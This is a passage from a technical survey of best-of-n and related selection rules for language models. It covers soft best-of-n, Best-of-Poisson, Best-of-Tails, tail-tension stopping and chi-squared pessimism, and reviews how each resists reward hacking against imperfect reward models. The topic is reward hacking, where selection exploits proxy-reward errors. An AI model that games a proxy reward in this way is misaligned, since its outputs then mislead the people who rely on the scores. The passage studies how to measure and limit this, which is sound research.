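For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune keeps the number of draws fixed and tunes the temperature. Lowering the temperature shifts weight towards higher percentiles, which helps as long as higher percentiles go with higher true reward among the weighted candidates. The algorithm simulates many batches of n candidates, calculates the weighted covariance between percentile and true reward in each, and finds the temperature at which these covariances average zero. This temperature applies to percentiles, not raw scores. The single-peak theorem doesn't cover this case, and the researchers report that simple estimators are numerically unstable.

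A root of the equation marks the worst setting if true reward falls before it rises. If there are two peaks, the search may find the lower one. Calculating T(n) at many values of n avoids both problems because it shows the whole curve, and it uses the same labels.

The number of labels limits both approaches, since best-of-n depends mostly on the top of the ranking, where a random set of responses has few examples. As a rule of thumb, the number of useful labels is the total divided by the coverage value of best-of-n, n²/(2n − 1). For n = 100, a set of 1,000 labelled responses provides about 20 useful labels. In the toy example, a random set of 100 responses contains no exploit 37% of the time, and HedgeTune would then have no basis for limiting n.

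### Best-of-Poisson

The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of draws.

1. Draw a whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and add 1, so that there is always at least one response.
2. Run ordinary best-of-n with that number of draws.

The average number of draws is μ + 1. The selected response has a percentile below x with probability x · e^(−μ(1−x)). The factor x is the chance that the guaranteed draw falls below x, and the exponential is the chance that all the extra draws do too.

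Best-of-Poisson's distribution is very close to the tilted policy for percentiles, in which a response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(u/τ). The researchers report that when both policies are set to give the same average percentile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference policy is larger by at most 0.007. Evaluating their formula gives a smaller maximum of about 0.0007, which means the two policies' probabilities for any event differ by less than 0.02.

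Ordinary best-of-n is nearly as close. Its KL gap peaks at about 0.023 when n = 3 and stays below 0.005 from n = 10 onwards. Best-of-Poisson's main advantage is therefore that μ can take any value, which allows milder selection than best-of-2. The researchers also suggest using Best-of-Poisson to try out different strengths of KL-penalized training without training a model for each. That works only if the training reward is the percentile, because tilting raw scores can give a very different policy.

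Best-of-Poisson is just as prone to reward hacking as best-of-n. In the toy example, its true reward peaks at 0.591, with 13.6 draws on average, compared with 0.595 for best-of-n. Both are well above the 0.486 for softmax selection on raw scores. An exploit scores 0.2 more than an excellent response but is only slightly higher in percentile, so tilting by percentile favours it much less than tilting by raw score does.

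### Tests with known true rewards

In the paper's first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The researchers made the proxy equal to the true reward except at the top of the range, where they reversed the order. They measured how often the selected summary's true reward exceeded a random summary's by at least 10%. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at its best temperature did about 10% better than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

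A more realistic experiment used small proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. In half the runs, 25% of the labels were wrong. The proxies were tested on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Less training data and more wrong labels made reward hacking worse. In some runs, true reward fell as soon as n rose above 1, so a single random draw was best. In a few others, it stayed flat or fell at small n and then rose suddenly at large n, a rise that a search limited to small n would miss.

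Soft best-of-n reached about the same peak as tuned best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n grew. This supports the earlier conclusion that softness mainly protects against drawing too many samples. According to the paper, an ordinary search over settings finds a good value when preference data are available but gold rewards are not.

### Best-of-Tails

A single setting for all prompts is a compromise, because the reward model may be accurate on one prompt and easy to exploit on another. *Best-of-Tails*, from March 2026, adjusts the selection rule for each prompt according to how the proxy rewards are distributed near their maximum.

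The method scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that the share of responses scoring within x of the maximum is roughly x^(1/κ). A larger tail index κ means that more responses score near the maximum. If κ = 1, the scores are spread evenly and 10% of responses lie within 0.1 of the maximum. If κ = 5, 63% do, and if κ = 0.2, only 0.001% do.

*Best-of-Tails* calls a large κ a "heavy tail", meaning that many responses score close to the maximum, while a light tail means that few do. "Heavy tail" usually refers, as in the work by Kwa and colleagues, to extreme values far above the rest, which a score with a fixed maximum cannot have.

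The algorithm works as follows.

1. Draw n responses and scale their proxy rewards to between 0 and 1.
2. Sort them from highest to lowest as r₍₁₎, r₍₂₎ and so on, and let K be about √n.
3. Estimate the tail index with the Hill estimator, κ̂ = (1/K) · Σᵢ log((1 − r₍K₊₁₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎)), where the sum covers the top K scores.
4. Set the order α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate over a set of prompts.
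5. Give each response the weight (1 + (α − 1) · r̂(y)/β)^(1/(α−1)) and choose one at random in proportion to the weights.

The order α refers to the Tsallis divergence, which averages a power of the density ratio w:

D_α = (E_{y∼π_ref}[w(y)^α] − 1)/(α(α − 1)).

It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2, it equals the chi-squared divergence in Huang and colleagues' convention, which includes the factor ½. As α goes from 1 to 2, the weights in step 5 change from exponential to linear.

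The argument for this adjustment is based on comparing upper bounds on regret. When many responses score near the maximum, the bound for exponential weights includes a penalty for reward-model error that grows like 1/β² as β shrinks, while the penalty for linear weights stays limited. When high scores are rare, exponential weights gain more proxy reward. The paper therefore recommends a higher α when more responses score near the maximum.

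For the four responses with scores of 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.90, K is 2 and κ̂ is (log(0.40/0.10) + log(0.40/0.35))/2, which is 0.76. If the median is also 0.76, α is 1.5. The table shows how often the rule returns the outlier at β = 0.1.

| Order α | With the published weights | With the missing constant restored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 87% |
| 2 | 32% | 79% |

The published weights leave out a constant, ν. Maximizing proxy reward minus β · D_α gives the density ratio (1 + (α − 1) · (r̂(y) − ν)/β)^(1/(α−1)), or zero where the expression in brackets is negative, with ν set so that the ratios average 1. ν cancels out of exponential weights because it scales them all equally, but it matters at any other α. At α = 2, it produces the cut-off of the chi-squared rule. Without it, the linear weights are 1 + r̂(y)/β, and however small β is, a score of 0.90 can't count more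 than 0.90/0.55, or about 1.6, times as much as a score of 0.55. In this example, the missing constant accounts for most of the apparent effect of α. It is also why the penalty for linear weights stays limited in the regret comparison as β shrinks.

The Hill estimate also depends on the chosen maximum score, and reward models trained on comparisons have no natural maximum. If the three highest scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, κ̂ is 0.75 with a maximum of 1 and 0.21 with a maximum of 1.5. A response that scores exactly the maximum makes the estimate infinite. The estimate is also noisy, with a standard error of about κ/√K, or 32% of κ for n = 100. The researchers warn about using fewer than 50 samples and about score distributions with several peaks.

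Setting κ₀ to the median gives half the prompts an α above 1.5 and half an α below it, however good the reward model is. The method also adapts only the shape of the weights, so users still have to choose β, and only true rewards provide direct evidence about which β works best.

### The tail-tension criterion

The tail-tension criterion of October 2026 estimates when to stop drawing samples. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) covers tasks where each answer is right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

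Suppose that the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean m_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with mean m_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n scores from a bell curve is roughly its mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. At small n the higher mean matters most, and at large n the wider spread does. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The two maxima are roughly equal at

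n* = exp((m_c − m_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The stopping rule estimates n* without labels.

1. Draw at least 32 responses and fit a mixture of two bell curves to their scores.
2. Treat the curve with the higher mean as the right answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower curve has the wider spread, calculate n*.
4. Stop if the number of draws has reached n*. Otherwise draw more, up to the planned budget, and repeat the fit.
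5. Return the highest-scoring response drawn so far.

The estimate is very sensitive to the fitted standard deviations. With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.4, n* is 23, but lowering the second standard deviation to 1.3 raises n* to 259.

Yano and colleagues tested the rule on 2,878 pairs of a language model and a mathematics or programming problem, with 10,000 responses per pair. Using the correct labels, they found that right answers had the higher mean score in 89% of pairs. In 71%, right answers had the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, the pattern that eventually leads to reward hacking. The opposite pattern, where stopping early could prevent a later recovery, occurred in only 1.4%.

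These figures support the assumption about right and wrong answers, but they don't show that the fitted curves correspond to right and wrong answers. A mixture of two curves always divides the scores into two groups, and those groups might reflect length or format instead of correctness.

The next table shows accuracy in percent with a budget of 8,192 samples. "Declining problems" are those where the researchers observed reward hacking.

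| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, stopping | Declining problems, n = 32 | Declining problems, no stopping | Declining problems, stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 27.6 |
| Skywork, 4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Skywork, 8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama RM-RB2, 8B | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32.0 |

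The rule used between a fifth and a third fewer samples with almost no change in overall accuracy. On the declining problems, it prevented only part of the loss in accuracy, and stopping at 32 samples would have worked much better. But stopping every problem at 32 would have lowered overall accuracy, which kept rising up to 8,192 samples with all four reward models. Evidently, many problems that meet the formal condition for reward hacking don't start to lose accuracy within a practical number of samples.

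Tail-tension stopping reached 33.9% accuracy at an average of 1,024 samples per problem, while variants of an earlier stopping rule reached at most 32.2%. The methods differed little at 64 samples or fewer.

### What the shape of the scores can reveal

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study heavy tails in the usual sense. They assume the chance of a proxy reward above t falls roughly like e^(−t^a), where a is 2 for a bell curve and below 1 for heavy tails. They prove that best-of-n raises the expected proxy reward by at most a constant multiple of (log n)^(1/a). Going from 10 samples to 1,000 triples log n, so this limit grows by a factor of 1.7 for a bell curve and 9 for a = ½.

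They conclude that best-of-n avoids the runaway proxy rewards that Kwa and colleagues showed are possible under a KL penalty. But the theorem limits only the proxy reward, and best-of-n still fails in the toy example, where no score exceeds 1.

A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues also suggests why the tail of the scores matters so little to best-of-n. Open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising each score to a power as high as 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-n would select the same responses and get the same true reward even when the distribution changes from light-tailed to heavy-tailed. Yano and colleagues also point out that best-of-n can keep improving when the scores as a whole are heavy-tailed, if right answers dominate the top scores.

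Even the complete distribution of scores can't show whether the highest ones are correct. Suppose half of all prompts follow the toy example, and the other half have the same score distribution but their top 1% of responses really are worth 1. A method that uses only scores has no basis for treating the two kinds differently. The best single n for all prompts is 30, which gives an average true reward of 0.68. Someone who knew which prompts had exploits could use n = 12 for those and a very large n for the rest, which would raise the average to nearly 0.80.

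A method without labels therefore needs an extra assumption. The tail-tension criterion assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one, which is usually true of the problems tested. *Best-of-Tails* assumes that the danger from errors depends on how many answers score near the top, but many may score there simply because the prompt is easy and most answers are good.

Score distributions are still useful for saving computation, because they can show when further draws are unlikely to raise the top score by much. A change in the distribution over time can also be a sign that a setting chosen earlier is out of date.

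Labeling a few top-ranked responses reveals much more about errors than labeling many random ones. In the toy example, best-of-100 returns an exploit 63% of the time, so ten responses selected this way will almost certainly include one, while a hundred random responses may well contain none.

### A tuning procedure

These results suggest the following order of work.

1. Set aside prompts that represent the intended use, and divide them into a tuning set and a test set.
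2. For each prompt, draw as many responses as the largest affordable n, and save them with their proxy rewards.
3. Obtain true rewards for the responses that each setting would select.
4. Compare settings over a wide range, including a single random draw and ordinary best-of-n. Increase n and M by doubling, and choose values of τ and β relative to the typical spread of scores within a prompt.
5. Choose the setting with the highest average true reward or win rate on the tuning set. If several are too close to separate, take the one that stays closest to the reference policy.
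6. Measure the chosen setting once on the test set.
7. Repeat the comparison when the language model, its sampling temperature, the reward model or the mix of prompts changes.

Step 3 needs only seven or eight labels per prompt, on average, to evaluate best-of-n at every n from 1 to 1,000. As n grows, the selected response changes only when a new draw beats all the earlier ones. The i-th draw does so with probability 1/i, and these probabilities add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 draws. For randomized rules, using the same random numbers at every setting also saves labels, because neighbouring settings then often return the same response.

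The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest difference that matters. Jinnai and colleagues came close to the best β for MBR-BoN with about ten prompts, but ten are too few to distinguish settings of similar quality. If two settings give different results on 20 of 200 right-or-wrong problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points, so a gain of 2 points could easily be chance. The test set is necessary because the setting that scores best in tuning was probably also lucky, so its tuning score is probably too high.

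A simple way to adapt selection strength is to tune it separately for broad groups of prompts, such as mathematics and general advice, when each group has enough labels. The labels can reveal that the reward model is reliable for one group and easy to exploit in another, which scores alone cannot.

The last step matters because the best setting depends on the reference policy as well as the reward model. If a new language model in the toy example produced exploits 3% of the time instead of 1%, with correspondingly fewer excellent responses, the best n would fall from 12 to 7. With the new model, the expected true reward would be 0.47 at n = 7, 0.44 at n = 12 and 0.26 at n = 32. Regularly labelling a few selected responses would reveal such a change even if the distribution of scores looked much the same.

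## How the guarantees compare with measured accuracy and win rates

The chi-squared rule has the best worst-case guarantee for expected reward, while tuned best-of-n and the top-fraction rule have the best guarantees for win rate. In experiments, the rules often perform similarly. Which one performs best depends mainly on the quality of the reward model and on whether the researchers tuned best-of-n as carefully as the rule they compared it with.

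### The chi-squared rule against best-of-8,192

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism, their chi-squared rule, on problems whose answers a program can check. They used the GSM8K test set, about 200 college-level multiple-choice questions on mathematics and chemistry from the MMLU benchmark, and 512 problems from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They generated about 20,000 responses to each problem, scored them with four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, and ran both rules on 50 random subsets of 8,192 responses each.

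The table shows the results with Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response, with its standard error. For example, a change of 10% would raise accuracy from 50% to 55%.

| Task | Rule | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best-of-n | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
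| | Pessimism | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| MMLU | Best-of-n | −5.6 ± 5.5 | 7.6 ± 6.1 | 25.4 ± 6.1 | 16.2 ± 6.4 |
| | Pessimism | −0.7 ± 4.8 | 14.3 ± 5.2 | 24.5 ± 5.6 | 21.1 ± 5.6 |
| MATH | Best-of-n | 3.3 ± 4.0 | 15.4 ± 4.3 | 41.7 ± 4.4 | 21.7 ± 4.2 |
| | Pessimism | 3.4 ± 3.8 | 18.4 ± 4.0 | 41.5 ± 4.3 | 26.7 ± 4.0 |

Pessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but only one difference is clear. On GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than a single response, while pessimism was 0.9% more accurate. If the two rules' errors are independent, that gap is more than four standard errors, and no other gap in the table is much larger than one standard error. Both rules were tested on the same problems, so the uncertainty about the gaps is probably smaller than this calculation assumes, but the paper gives no standard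 errors for the differences.

The researchers repeated the test with three more language models, leaving out MATH for one of them, which brought the total to 44 comparisons. A pattern appears when these are sorted by reward model. Each difference below is the percentage change for pessimism minus that for best-of-n.

| Reward model | Pessimism higher | Best-of-n higher | Median difference | Range of differences |
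|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 10 | 0 (one tie) | +3.3 | 0 to +30.5 |
| Gemma-RM | 10 | 1 | +1.9 | −1.3 to +6.7 |
| Llama-RM | 4 | 7 | −0.3 | −3.6 to +2.4 |
| ArmoRM | 4 | 7 | −0.8 | −10.7 to +5.0 |

Pessimism did better than best-of-n in 20 of 22 comparisons with the two weaker reward models, but best-of-n did better in 14 of 22 with the two stronger ones. This is consistent with pessimism working by limiting reward hacking, because an accurate reward model leaves little hacking to prevent. Pessimism can also give up a sizable gain. With Mistral-7B and ArmoRM on GSM8K, best-of-n improved accuracy by 63.7% and pessimism by only 53.2%.

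Six of the 44 differences exceed two standard errors, again assuming the errors are independent. Five of the six favour pessimism, all with OASST, and the sixth is the Mistral result with ArmoRM.

### What changes when best-of-n is tuned

Those tables compare pessimism at its best β with best-of-n at a fixed n of 8,192. The researchers don't describe a separate set of problems for choosing β, so pessimism's figures may also be slightly too high. The choice of n matters more. In the toy example, the chi-squared rule beats best-of-n by 0.005 in expected true reward if both are tuned, and by 0.600 if n is 8,192.

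Best-of-n with n = 1 returns a single response, so its change in accuracy is zero. If n is tuned, best-of-n should therefore never score below zero, apart from noise. With n fixed at 8,192, it scored below zero in nine comparisons, all with OASST. Tuning n would reduce pessimism's advantage on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini from 6.5 points to at most 0.9. Pessimism's largest advantage anywhere, with Mistral on MATH, would fall from 30.5 points to at most 10.3. In three of the nine comparisons, pessimism also scored below zero, so tuned best-of-n would have won. The remaining advantages are probably smaller than these upper limits, because best-of-n often improves at small n before it declines.

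The researchers may also have tuned β over too narrow a range. A very large β makes the chi-squared rule choose almost at random, and a very small one makes it behave like best-of-n, so with a wide enough range, pessimism should do at least as well as both. The three results below zero could be noise, but the 10.5-point loss to best-of-n with Mistral and ArmoRM is harder to explain that way. The researchers probably didn't try a small enough β, in which case pessimism can do better with a strong reward model than the tables show.

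Huang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against n. With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, but with some stronger reward models it kept rising over the whole range of n. The pessimistic method falls back to best-of-n when its rule rejects every candidate, so its curves at small n partly show best-of-n results. This didn't affect the tables, because the rule always accepted at least one of the 8,192 samples.

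The researchers themselves conclude that properly tuned best-of-n and pessimism perform similarly. Sriraman and Block go further, writing that tuned best-of-n "mostly outperformed" the chi-squared rule in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. Adam Block is an author of both papers, so he is partly reassessing his own earlier results. The tables don't include tuned best-of-n, so they can't show on their own which method is better.

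Both papers attribute the similarity to the right-or-wrong answers, for which the theory already predicts that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

The paper's only test without right-or-wrong answers used AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests. GPT-4o-mini compared the selected responses with ordinary ones from the same language model, Gemma-2-2B. To limit the cost, the researchers used only 128 requests and 5 subsets of responses for each. The trends resembled those on the other tasks, but the results were too noisy to distinguish the two rules. With 128 requests, the standard error of a win rate can be as large as 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences worth detecting.

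These experiments also make it hard to judge how much computation pessimism could save. At larger β, the chi-squared rule accepts a response after fewer draws. But the researchers had already used all 8,192 responses to find the cut-off, so stopping early saved no computation. A practical version would have to estimate the cut-off from a smaller batch.

### Comparisons in *Best-of-Tails*

*Best-of-Tails* is close to a replication, since it uses the same reward models, the same three sets of checkable problems and three of the same language models. It compares four rules: best-of-n, soft best-of-n, the chi-squared rule and its own method, which adapts the shape of the weights to each prompt. It tests values of n from 1 to 1,024 and averages each result over 10 trials.

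The paper presents its results as curves of true reward against proxy reward. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically improved and then declined. The chi-squared rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive method's advantage varied:

- With Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM on MATH, it beat all three other rules.
- With Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM on MMLU, it matched best-of-n.
- With Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM on GSM8K, it behaved like the chi-squared rule.

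In its "human-preference" evaluation, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters answered 805 open-ended AlpacaFarm prompts. The pattern was the same as on the checkable problems. The true reward came from Alpaca-RM, a reward model trained on human preferences, rather than from human judges. Alpaca-RM may share some of the proxies' biases, such as favoring long answers, in which case it would miss some of the reward hacking.

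The comparison with the chi-squared rule is more seriously flawed because the paper's version leaves out the cut-off θ, so selection stays weak however small β is. In the toy example, the highest expected true reward is 0.433 without the cut-off and 0.600 with it.

The paper's sensitivity test suggests that the experiments used these weaker weights. When the researchers lowered β from 1 to 0.001 on GSM8K with n = 1,024, the chi-squared baseline remained stable. With the cut-off, such a small β would restrict selection to responses with scores near the top, so the baseline should have changed considerably. The early levelling-off may therefore come from the missing cut-off rather than from a weakness of chi-squared pessimism.

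Leaving out the cut-off also affects the adaptive method, but less. When β is very small, its published weights are approximately the score raised to the power 1 + κ₀/κ̂, where κ̂ is the tail estimate for the prompt and κ₀ is the median estimate. For a typical prompt, this squares the score. The expected true reward in the toy example is then 0.521, which is higher than the 0.433 from the weakened chi-squared rule but lower than the 0.600 from the rule with its cut-off. The omission therefore puts the chi-squared rule below the adaptive method in this example, and something similar could have happened in the experiments.

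The comparisons with best-of-n and soft best-of-n don't have this problem. They are good evidence that the adaptive method declines less at large n, but weaker evidence that it reaches a higher peak, because the paper doesn't describe tuning the softmax temperature separately for each combination of models and tasks.

### Evidence from late 2026

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that reward hacking occurs but is often confined to particular tasks. In the robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues, best-of-n still helped on average when the simulator that scored the movements was wrong. Averaged over three kinds of simulator error, increasing n from 1 to 75 raised safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, violations fell to 4.5%, so the errors removed most of the safety benefit.

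Performance on some tasks got much worse as n grew. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completions fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. When it had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50. The researchers chose these examples because they showed strong reward hacking, and each percentage comes from only ten episodes.

A separate analysis shows why the errors became more harmful as n grew. For a fixed set of decisions, Khattar and colleagues rejected every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then selected the remaining movement that made the most progress. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement still rose, from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The filter can't remove these movements because the simulator predicts that they are safe, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one.

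Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested several language models and learned reward models on several kinds of checkable problems. They found few cases where the reward model failed among the highest-scoring responses, all in code generation. A cap did about as well as soft best-of-n in their tests.

This is consistent with the finding by Yano and colleagues that 71% of their model–problem pairs met the formal condition for eventual reward hacking, because in many of those pairs it would begin only at impractically large n.

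Gui and colleagues also show that even normally distributed noise can make best-of-n worse than a random draw, if the noise is largest for the worst responses. If bad responses get much more variable scores than good ones, most of the highest scores may go to bad responses. The earlier argument by Gao and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the true reward.

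### The bounds at realistic values

The bounds on expected reward depend mainly on √(Cε²). Suppose good responses make up 1% of the model's output, so C = 100, and ε² = 0.01 with rewards between 0 and 1. Then √(Cε²) is 1, the full reward range, so the bound guarantees nothing. The lower bound for the same values is 0.25, so in the worst case every selection rule falls short of the target by at least a quarter of the range.

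The theorem also multiplies √(Cε²) by an unspecified constant. The short proof for the chi-squared rule, which assumes exact sampling and the ideal β, gives a constant of 2. With that constant and C = 100, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires a typical error ε of at most 0.005, or half a percent of the reward range.

The requirement is less extreme for easier problems but still demanding. If a share p of the responses is correct, a target that returns only correct ones has C = 1/p. A random draw has a regret of 1 − p against this target, so the bound is useful only if 2√(ε²/p) is less than 1 − p, which means

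ε² < p(1 − p)²/4.

A reward model that gave every response the same score, p, would have an error of p(1 − p). When half the responses are correct, the reward model must eliminate at least 87.5% of that error before the theorem guarantees any improvement over a random draw. When 80% are correct, it must eliminate 95%. Choosing a less accurate target doesn't help, because its better coverage doesn't make up for its smaller gain in accuracy.

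In practice, selection works with much worse reward models than this. Huang and colleagues warn that their bounds may be conservative because mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality.

For win rate, the corresponding quantity is M · ε_pw, the density-ratio cap times the pairwise error. With a pairwise error of 25%, this exceeds 1 for any M above 4, so the theorem gives no guarantee for selection stronger than that.

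A direct calculation gives a more useful figure for the top-fraction rule, because it needs neither a target policy nor unspecified constants. Assume that n is large and no scores are tied. The rule's win rate under the proxy is 1 − 1/(2M). Comparisons between two responses in the top fraction average ½ under any reward, so the true win rate can be lower only if the proxy misorders pairs with one response inside the top fraction and one outside. Each of these pairs counts twice in ε_pw, once in each order. The true win rate is therefore at least

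1 − 1/(2M) − M · ε_pw/2.

This floor is highest at M = 1/√ε_pw, where it equals 1 − √ε_pw.

| Pairwise error | Best M for the floor | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 50% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 68% |
| 4% | 5 | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | 90% |

The guarantee is quite informative at a pairwise error of 4%, but at 25% it is no better than the win rate of a random draw. Unlike the bound on expected reward, it depends only on a quantity that one can estimate by labelling random pairs of responses.

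Measured win rates can be far higher than the guaranteed minimum. The most accurate proxy that Ichihara and colleagues tested had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the gold reward model on the helpfulness prompts. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, that correlation corresponds to a pairwise error of about 22% and a guaranteed win rate of 53%. Yet best-of-128 with this proxy beat a random response 99.2% of the time, according to the gold reward model.

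The gap arises because the guarantee must cover the worst case, in which the proxy's mistakes involve the responses that the rule selects. Most of this proxy's mistakes were probably in ranking responses of similar quality, where they do little harm.

### What the theory predicts and what it leaves open

The theory predicts the shape of the measured curves well. With a weak reward model, best-of-n performance tends to rise and then fall as n grows, and a fixed penalty or cap makes it level off. The theory also correctly predicts that protection against reward hacking matters more when the reward model is worse, and that tuned best-of-n is hard to beat on problems with right-or-wrong answers.

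The guarantees can't predict how large the gains will be, because a single error figure like ε² or ε_pw doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose one reward model overrates the worst 1% of responses and another underrates the best 1% by the same amount. Their mean squared errors are equal, but best-of-n may choose worthless responses at large n with the first model, while with the second it only misses some excellent ones. A penalty strong enough to protect against the first model's errors would be too cautious for the second. Huang and colleagues note that their rule may be too conservative when the proxy underestimates the true reward by a large margin.

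For the same reason, formulas based on the worst case can't supply the best setting for a real reward model.

A rule with an optimal worst-case guarantee can also do worse than a simpler one on a particular task, as the chi-squared rule did against best-of-n on GSM8K with Mistral and ArmoRM.

### How to compare the rules fairly

A fair comparison should tune every rule with the procedure from the previous section, using about the same number of candidate settings and the same labelled prompts. This includes tuning n for best-of-n, because a new rule can easily beat best-of-8,192 when the reward model is weak.

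*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) offers one way to tune that baseline. It estimates the performance of best-of-n from logged data, using the fact that a response's rank determines its probability of selection. It then chooses n using confidence bounds that hold for all the candidate values at once, with a guarantee against doing harm.

The rules should also be compared at equal computing budgets, counting every draw and every call to the reward model, including those used only to find a cut-off. One useful comparison gives each rule the same maximum number of draws and lets it use fewer, which shows what a user can achieve with a given budget. Another fixes the same large n for every rule, which shows how much protection each offers if someone sets n too high. The tables by Huang and colleagues are informative only about this protection.

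The judge should be independent of the proxy. For mathematics and programming, the judge can be an answer checker or a set of tests not used to train the reward model. For open-ended requests, people should judge at least a sample of the selected responses without knowing which rule selected each one. If another reward model does most of the judging, it should be trained on different data, and the researchers should check whether both models give longer answers higher scores.

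Results should cover the whole range of n, because two rules can have the same peak and very different declines. On checkable problems this requires little extra work. Suppose we have labelled m responses to a prompt and ranked them by score. If we choose n of them at random, the response ranked j-th from the top has the highest score with probability

(m − j choose n − 1) / (m choose n).

For m = 4 and n = 2, the probabilities from the highest-ranked response to the lowest are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Summing each response's true reward times its probability gives the exact average for best-of-n over all subsets of size n, without simulation. Randomized rules still need simulated subsets.

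The pool of responses must be much larger than the largest n. When Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 responses from about 20,000, the highest-scoring response in the pool appeared in at least a third of the subsets. The 50 repetitions for each problem therefore depended heavily on the same few responses. Adding problems would have improved precision more than adding repetitions.

If two rules give different results on 10% of right-or-wrong problems, estimating the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point requires about 1,000 problems, five times the number of MMLU questions in these tests. Researchers should calculate the standard error from the difference on each prompt, because combining the two rules' separate standard errors usually overstates the uncertainty.

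The test should include both weak and strong reward models, because the ranking of the rules often reversed between them. It should also include tasks with degrees of quality, such as proofs that experts grade in several parts, where the theory predicts a real advantage for the chi-squared rule. Neither Huang and colleagues nor *Best-of-Tails* tested the top-fraction rule, although applying it to already scored responses takes only a few lines of code.
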